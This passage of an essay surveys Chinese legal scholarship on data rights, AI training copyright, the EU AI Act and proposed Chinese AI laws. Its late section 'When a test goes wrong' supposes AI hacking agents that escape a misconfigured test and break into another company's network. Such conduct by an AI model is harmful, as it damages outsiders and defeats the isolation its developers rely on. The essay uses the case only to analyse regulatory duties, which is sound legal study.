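Wang Liming disagreed with Ding later the same year in *数据何以确权* (2023; roughly, "How to establish rights in data"). Wang argues that companies spend money and labour turning traces of activity into usable data, and will do less of this if they can't count on a return. Clear rights also help trade, in Wang's view, because buyers want to know that the seller is entitled to sell. Wang expects that without such rights, companies will put stronger technical barriers around their data, leaving less available to everyone else.

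Wang's best argument concerns the Anti-Unfair Competition Law, which Ding relies on instead. Chinese courts have often used it to punish companies for free-riding on a competitor's data. Wang asks why free-riding is wrong if the competitor has no protected interest in the data. He adds that the law covers only disputes between competitors, and that judges have had to rely on its vague catch-all clauses.

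Wang proposes a two-tier structure that separates the sources of data from the processors who turn it into a dataset. On Dianping, a restaurant review site, the company would own the dataset as a whole and could use it, profit from it, sell it and stop others from interfering with it. Diners would keep their rights over personal information, and restaurants would keep their existing contractual and intellectual property rights. These rights would normally take priority over the company's property right. Ordinary users would get no property right in the data, because they put no extra labour into it.

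Wang's proposal is in one respect better for the small shop than Ding's. Where a contract does not specify whether the shop may consult, copy and correct its data, Wang would have courts infer that right. He would also let them strike down unfair standard terms. The shop would generally have no right to portability, but if it grew large enough to run its own data-processing system, it could become a processor with property rights of its own.

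There is also some evidence that protection encourages investment. Yang Jing, Chen Zhibin and Feng Sixian studied China's first pilot schemes for intellectual property in data in *数据知识产权保护与企业数据技术创新* (2026; roughly, "Data intellectual property protection and firms' innovation in data technology"). They used a language model to identify data-related patents among listed companies from 2015 to 2024, and compared how innovation changed with and without the pilots. The pilots significantly increased innovation, especially in state-owned firms and firms whose business was built on data. This supports Wang's argument about incentives. But patents do not measure how easily other companies could get data, which is Ding's concern, and the pilots fall short of the full ownership that Wang proposes.

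Legislators have since strengthened the rules on conduct. The law firm 汉坤 (Han Kun, 2026) reports that Article 13 of the Anti-Unfair Competition Law, as revised in 2025, forbids companies from obtaining or using others' lawful data by improper means, such as bypassing technical protections. This is close to what Ding recommended, and it gives judges a more specific rule than the catch-all clauses. It does not fully answer Wang, because courts must still decide when data lawfully counts as someone else's.

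### Zhou Hanhua's different objection

Zhou Hanhua of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences also rejects data property rights, but mainly because he thinks they would add nothing useful. In *数据确权的误区* (2023; roughly, "Misconceptions about data property rights"), he borrows a distinction from American legal theory. Under a property rule, anyone who wants a thing must first agree a price with its owner. Under a liability rule, they may take it without consent and later pay compensation set by a court. Zhou argues that only a liability rule can work for data, because many parties use data at once and nobody possesses it the way people possess land.

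He then argues that Chinese law already gives data more protection than a liability rule would. Courts in Zhejiang province decided ten data disputes by judgment between 2016 and mid-2021, and found unfair competition in nine of them. Adding layers of ownership would create an anticommons, in which so many people can block a use that nobody benefits. Zhou's warning applies fairly well to the bundles of rights that several Chinese scholars have proposed, but less to Wang's scheme, which gives ordinary users no property rights.

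But Zhou's two main claims are hard to reconcile. He says that data can only be protected by a liability rule, but also that China's consent requirements already protect personal information as strongly as a property rule would. If the second claim is true, a stronger rule is evidently possible, and the question is whether it would do more good than harm. Ding's argument is better suited to answering this because he considers what exclusion would do to each kind of data.

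### Training data and copyright

Ding argues that AI could not progress without the large pools of data he wants to keep intact, so the law should not strictly limit the collection of personal information or give individuals too much control over it. He would let companies collect personal information if they do not misuse it and if users as a group have some say and share in the benefits. These conditions are harder to enforce for AI than for a database. A company can delete a customer's record much more easily than it can remove the record's influence from a trained model, so checks made after collection may be too late.

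Copyright raises a separate question because novelists, for example, already have an exclusive right in their work. Ding opposes new property rights in data but accepts that original works deserve copyright. He also stresses that copyright law lets the public use works in some ways without permission or payment. Other Chinese scholars are divided on whether AI training should be one of those uses.

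Cao Xinming and Fan Ye argue in *生成式人工智能数据训练的合理使用规则研究* (2024; roughly, "Fair use rules for training generative AI") that developers can't realistically negotiate a licence for every work in a training set. They propose writing a specific exception for training into the regulations under the Copyright Law, with two conditions from international copyright law: the use must not conflict with the normal exploitation of the work or unreasonably harm the author's legitimate interests.

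Rights holders can reply that the current law does not allow this. *A Study of Fair Use in Training AI Corpora* (2026) describes the view that training a commercial model is infringement because it falls outside the statute's listed exceptions. 汉坤 warns clients that loading and storing works during training may well violate the right of reproduction. Rights holders also object to bearing the cost of someone else's product. *生成式人工智能训练数据利用作品的法定许可* (2025; roughly, "A statutory licence for training generative AI on works") addresses this complaint by proposing that developers could use works without permission but would have to pay a set rate. Cao and Fan think such a system would cost too much to run, since someone would have to set the rates and find the rights holders.

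*人工智能数据训练的合理使用路径证成* (2025; roughly, "The case for fair use in AI training") compares two early cases, a Chinese one about the superhero Ultraman and an American one about the legal database Westlaw, and finds that the courts reached opposite conclusions on fair use. In the American case, a federal court in Delaware ruled in February 2025 against Ross Intelligence, which had used Westlaw material to build a competing legal research tool.

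A rule about conduct would make that competition matter a great deal, and would be more lenient toward a developer whose model did not replace the works it learned from. Chinese competition law already applies a similar test to scraping. According to 汉坤, large-scale copying from a public platform without permission may be unlawful if the result substantially replaces the platform's own service. So a developer who won a copyright exception for training could still lose to Dianping if its chatbot had copied the site's reviews and people used the chatbot instead of Dianping to choose restaurants.

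## AI risk, the EU AI Act and a Chinese AI law

Copyright and competition law deal with how a developer obtained its data, but AI can also cause harm unrelated to the data's origin, as when a self-driving car misjudges a junction or a hiring tool rejects every applicant over 50. The EU's AI Act covers such dangers with one set of rules for nearly every civilian field. Ding translated the Act in 2024 and published a critique the same year, arguing that China should not simply follow it.

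### How the Act sorts AI

The Act has four levels of risk. It bans a few practices, including social scoring and manipulation likely to cause significant harm. Police may use live facial recognition in public places only for a few purposes, and they normally need authorisation first.

The Act allows high-risk systems but imposes heavy duties. Some systems count as high-risk because they are part of a product, such as a lift, that EU safety law already requires an outside body to check. Others do because they serve a purpose on the Act's list, which includes hiring, marking exams, scoring people's credit and controlling borders. Before selling such a system, the provider must assess its risks, check its training data, write technical documentation and make human oversight possible. At the next level down, the main duty is transparency. For example, people must be able to tell that they are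 talking to a chatbot. The Act imposes almost no duties for systems at the lowest level, such as spam filters.

General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have separate rules because they have no single use. Their providers must document each model, give information to companies that build on it, and publish a summary of the training data. If a model poses "systemic risk", its provider must also test it for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, secure it against attack and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. A provider may contest this presumption, and the European Commission may also classify models below that threshold as posing systemic risk.

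### Ding's objections

In *人工智能风险的法律规制* (roughly, "The legal regulation of AI risk"), Ding (2024) accepts that these classes are reasonable up to a point but sees a tension within them, because the Act tries to control both the risks of dangerous products and the risks to fundamental rights. An automatic brake and a hiring tool, which are not Ding's examples, show why the two kinds of risk fit together badly. An engineer can measure how often the brake fails, and a regulator can set a maximum failure rate before anyone sells it. But no laboratory test can settle whether the hiring tool treats people fairly, because that depends on the job, the applicants and what the employer does with the score. Yet both systems go through similar documentation and assessment before sale.

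Ding also calls the grades unscientific and rigid. Xu Wei and Zhang Limei (2024) take a similar view in *人工智能立法：欧盟经验与中国路径* (roughly, "AI legislation: the EU's experience and China's path"). They give the example of self-driving cars, which could keep their high-risk label even if better technology and roads make them much safer. They also say that the ban on subliminal influence, read strictly, could cover ordinary recommendation feeds, but that goes too far because the ban applies only where the influence seriously distorts someone's behaviour and is likely to cause significant harm.

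The Act is also less rigid than these critics suggest. The Commission can add uses to the high-risk list or remove them, and a system on the list can be exempt if it performs only a narrow task and does not profile people. But the categories are still broad. Credit scoring, for example, is high-risk whatever the size of the loan.

Ding's third complaint is that the Act regulates generative AI and large models badly. A threshold based on computing power does ignore context, but it is meant to identify models powerful enough that a fault could spread through thousands of uses at once, which no deployer can deal with alone.

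He traces all these problems to the pursuit of uniform regulation. According to Xu Wei and Zhang Limei, the European Commission considered a sector-by-sector approach but chose a single law, partly because negotiating a separate law for each sector would have taken too much time and effort, and partly to stop 27 member states from splitting the market with different rules. China has one national legislature and does not face this second problem, so Ding's advice to China is more convincing than his criticism of the EU.

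### Regulating those who use AI

Ding proposes instead that the law mainly regulate whoever applies AI, or the finished product that contains it, according to the industry and its existing legal relationships. A hospital that used AI to read scans would answer to the health authorities, and a carmaker to the transport authorities. Companies that develop AI systems would mostly regulate themselves, except where national security or major public safety is at stake. Public authorities would face different rules from companies. For risks that arise in the market, Ding would rely on tort law, which lets people sue after they are harmed.

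One advantage is that developers would not be held responsible for decisions they cannot control. Fudan University's *Legislative Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Requires an Iterative Approach* (2026) is an interview with Yao Xu, who heads the university's centre on AI governance. Yao says that no country makes foundation model developers liable without limit for what others do with their models, and that most liability falls on products and applications. Anyone can download an open model, so its developer often cannot know who is using it.

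But deployers often cannot control the model either. Cheng Ying of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology makes this point in *人工智能法：必要性与可行性* (roughly, "An AI law: necessity and feasibility"), a symposium by Yang Jianjun, Zhang Linghan, Zhou Hui and colleagues (2024). She would divide liability between the developer of a foundation model and those who build on it. If a model misreads scans from one type of machine, each hospital may see only a few odd results, while the developer could find the pattern and fix the error for all of them. Ding's approach gives the developer a reason to do this only if hospitals or patients can sue successfully.

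### Tort law for many small losses

Ding thinks tort law needs substantial reform before it can serve this purpose. In *从网络、个人信息到人工智能* (roughly, "From the internet and personal information to AI"), Ding (2025) argues that traditional tort law developed around deliberate, small-scale harm, in which one person injures another and the effects stop there. With digital technology, many people may each lose a little, harms from many sources may add up, and the way a platform governs people may harm large numbers of them. In some cases, the only complaint is that someone has created a risk.

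Ding therefore wants courts to change in three ways. They should focus less on a defendant's state of mind and the exact chain of causes, and more on who ought to bear responsibility. They should aim for reasonable deterrence and prevention as well as compensation. They should also protect the welfare of whole groups, whereas they now mostly give relief to individuals.

In an invented example, a fault in a navigation app's AI model sends 10 million drivers on needlessly long routes, costing each of them 3 yuan in fuel. The total loss is 30 million yuan, and the company could have prevented it by spending 2 million on testing. Hardly anyone would sue over 3 yuan, and a driver who did would struggle to prove that the model, and not the traffic, caused the detour. If 1,000 drivers sued and won, the company would pay 3,000 yuan in damages, so skipping the tests would still save it almost 2 million.

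A claim on behalf of all the drivers changes this. The claimant can use the company's records to show that the model lengthened the average route, even if nobody can prove what happened on a particular trip. If H is the total loss and p is the chance that such a claim succeeds, damages of H/p make the company's expected payment equal to the loss. If p is one half, the court would award 60 million yuan, the expected payment would be 30 million, and the 2 million for testing would be well worth spending. Sending each driver a payment might cost more than 3 yuan, so the court could instead order lower prices or a payment to a fund for drivers, which would still deter the company.

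Chinese law already contains some of what Ding wants. Under the PIPL, a company that harms someone by mishandling their personal information is liable unless it proves it was not at fault. Ding argues that the tort provisions of the Civil Code include both traditional and modern law, and that courts should use the modern part more. He expects critics to object to giving tort law a public, regulatory function, and thinks he can answer them.

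A judge would rarely know p, and if the judge set damages far too high, companies might withdraw useful services. A regulator could also fine the navigation company 30 million yuan without any change to tort law. The main advantage of group claims is that drivers would not have to wait for a regulator to act.

### The 2023 rules on generative AI

China's rules on generative AI moved towards Ding's position before he published his critique. 川島 (2025), in *中国生成AI規制における「規制と技術革新」の均衡点* (roughly, "The balance between regulation and innovation in China's rules on generative AI"), describes the CAC's April 2023 draft as very restrictive and covering everything from development to services offered to the public. Three months later, the CAC and six other departments issued a final version that allowed much more room for innovation.

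A contributor to DigiChina's *How will China’s Generative AI Regulations Shape the Future?* objected that the draft would make the original developer liable even for a client's choices about how to design an app. The final text excluded research and internal use from its scope. The law firm 汉坤 attributes the revisions to public comments and says they reduced the burden on developers and reassured companies that wanted to use AI internally. The change to research may have mattered less than it seems because, as the DigiChina contributor noted, the draft nominally covered research but its other articles placed duties only on providers.

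Excluding internal use fits awkwardly with contextual regulation. The measures do not cover a company that uses a chatbot to write its employees' performance reviews, because the public cannot use the service. But the employees may have much more at stake than someone who uses a public chatbot to plan a holiday. The PIPL may still protect them if the company makes automated decisions about them.

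### One law or many

The State Council included a draft AI law in its legislative plans for both 2023 and 2024, so scholars had reason to expect one. According to Xu Wei and Zhang Limei, Ding argued in *全球比较下的我国人工智能立法* (2024; roughly, "China's AI legislation in global comparison") that legislators should begin with laws that meet practical needs in particular fields and settings, and consider a unified law later.

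Zhang Linghan (2024) would start with a general AI law. In *中国需要一部怎样的《人工智能法》？* (roughly, "What kind of AI law does China need?"), she argues that this law should promote development, put people first and consist of general provisions that legislators can add to over time. She thinks China needs such a law partly because countries now compete over rules as well as technology.

These positions are partly compatible, since broad principles can coexist with detailed rules for each sector. Zhang herself wrote in her 2026 article that China's approach stands out for quick, targeted responses to concrete problems. The main disagreement is over what should come first and how much a general law should require of developers.

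Ding has support on timing. Zhou Hanhua, who also opposed data property rights, argues in *论我国人工智能立法的定位* (2024; roughly, "The role of China's AI legislation") that China should take small steps and avoid uniform laws that are hard to reverse. Yao doubts that a comprehensive law is the best path, though he thinks the EU's grading of risks is worth trying. The best objection to starting with rules for individual sectors is that no regulator may take responsibility for problems that cross sectors. Xu Wei and Zhang Limei warn that China's many regulators may compete for power over some issues and pass others to each other. They recommend a general law with more specific rules under it.

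Two of the scholars' drafts show what a general law might require. Zhang's group, from seven universities, published the Scholars' Draft in March 2024. Zhang explains that its strictest duties apply to "critical AI", which covers AI in critical infrastructure, AI with a major effect on people's lives, freedom or dignity, and foundation models above a certain level of capability. Developers and providers of critical AI would have to assess and disclose risks and prepare for emergencies. The draft also has special provisions for nine applications, including medicine, the courts and self-driving cars. These provisions are the part closest to Ding's approach. In AGORA's English text, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People’s Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)* (2024) would let people who may be significantly affected by AI ask for a new decision involving a human. That goes beyond the PIPL's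 rights to an explanation and to refuse a purely automated decision.

The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences' Model Law relies on permits. DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023) sets out a "negative list" of AI products and services that nobody may develop or offer without permission from a national AI office. The office would normally have 45 days to decide on a complete application. Everything outside the list would require only registration. Zhou Hui explains that version 2.0 would exempt pure development and services with few users from registration. His group avoided a full scale of risk grades because unclear grades would make it hard for companies to plan.

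Ding would presumably find the Model Law's permit requirement too broad unless the list was limited to national security and major public safety. But the law does take some account of context, because a company with a permit must apply again if a new use or a new group of users changes the risks. This would help when a system moves from a shop to a lender, provided the system was already on the list.

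### Harm that money cannot repair

Liability after harm works badly when the damage exceeds the company's assets. Suppose a start-up owns 100 million yuan and its product has a 1% chance each year of causing 10 billion yuan of damage. The expected harm is 100 million yuan a year. But the company can lose only what it owns, so its expected payment is 1 million yuan a year, and it has little financial reason to spend more than that on prevention. Higher damages would not help. Compulsory insurance might help if insurers checked the product before covering it, but the Scholars' Draft only encourages companies to buy insurance.

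Ding's approach covers some of these cases. He would regulate finished products by sector, so regulators could still test cars and medical devices before sale. His exception for major public safety would allow rules for developers whose systems could cause a disaster. He is also interested in deterrence and in liability for creating risks, so courts would not always have to wait for an injury before acting.

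The gap is widest for irreversible harm that is not large enough to threaten public safety. If an AI companion encourages a lonely user's suicide, damages paid to the family come too late. China's rules on AI companions therefore require companies to guard against emotional dependence in advance. A contextual regulator could easily defend such a rule, but the rule implies that the market risks Ding would leave to tort law sometimes need preventive duties too.

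### When a test goes wrong

AI can also do harm before it is put to use. Suppose a developer tests how well its AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, can hack into computers. The test should be isolated, but a configuration error leaves the agents connected to the internet, and they break into another company's network.

This paragraph checks Ding's 2024 argument against this case and does not report his own views on it. Most of his approach does not apply, because nobody has deployed the agents in a hospital or a bank, there is no finished product, and the developer is running the test itself. The parts that still apply are tort law and the exception for public safety.

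Tort law is of some use here if the victim can identify the developer and the developer can pay. But a lawsuit cannot undo an intrusion, and the next intrusion might hit a hospital's network.

Whether the exception applies depends on what "major" means. If it refers to damage already done, a break-in at one company may not qualify. If it refers to what the system could do, agents that attack outsiders without permission clearly raise a question of public safety. The second reading makes more sense, since an exception that applied only after a disaster would add little to tort law. Under that reading, regulators could require developers to isolate dangerous tests and stop them when something goes wrong. These duties would be contextual in Ding's sense, because they would apply to a particular activity and protect the outsiders it endangers.

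However, a regulator cannot apply the exception without knowing what is happening inside a company. It would need reports from every developer of sufficiently capable models, including those whose tests had gone well so far. This fairly uniform duty on providers resembles the EU rules on systemic risk that Ding criticises.

The Chinese proposals would treat such tests differently. The 2023 measures would not cover them. The Model Law could require a permit before development began if its list included agents of this kind. The Scholars' Draft exempts scientific research, but Han Xuzhi of the East China University of Political Science and Law argues that an AI law should exempt only pure research and cover development aimed at a product.

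The EU faces a similar question. The AI Act generally excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. It is debatable whether a closed test that accidentally reaches the internet counts as testing in real-world conditions.

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their market access, and fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In November 2025 the Commission had also proposed the Digital Omnibus, which was meant to loosen other rules by relaxing limits on the use of data for training and postponing the duties on high-risk systems. In May 2026 Yao said that many problems remained in applying the high-risk rules, and that later adjustments would be extremely difficult. These difficulties support Ding's complaint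 about the risk grades, but the Act also gives the Commission wide powers over model providers, whom Ding would regulate only to protect national security and major public safety.
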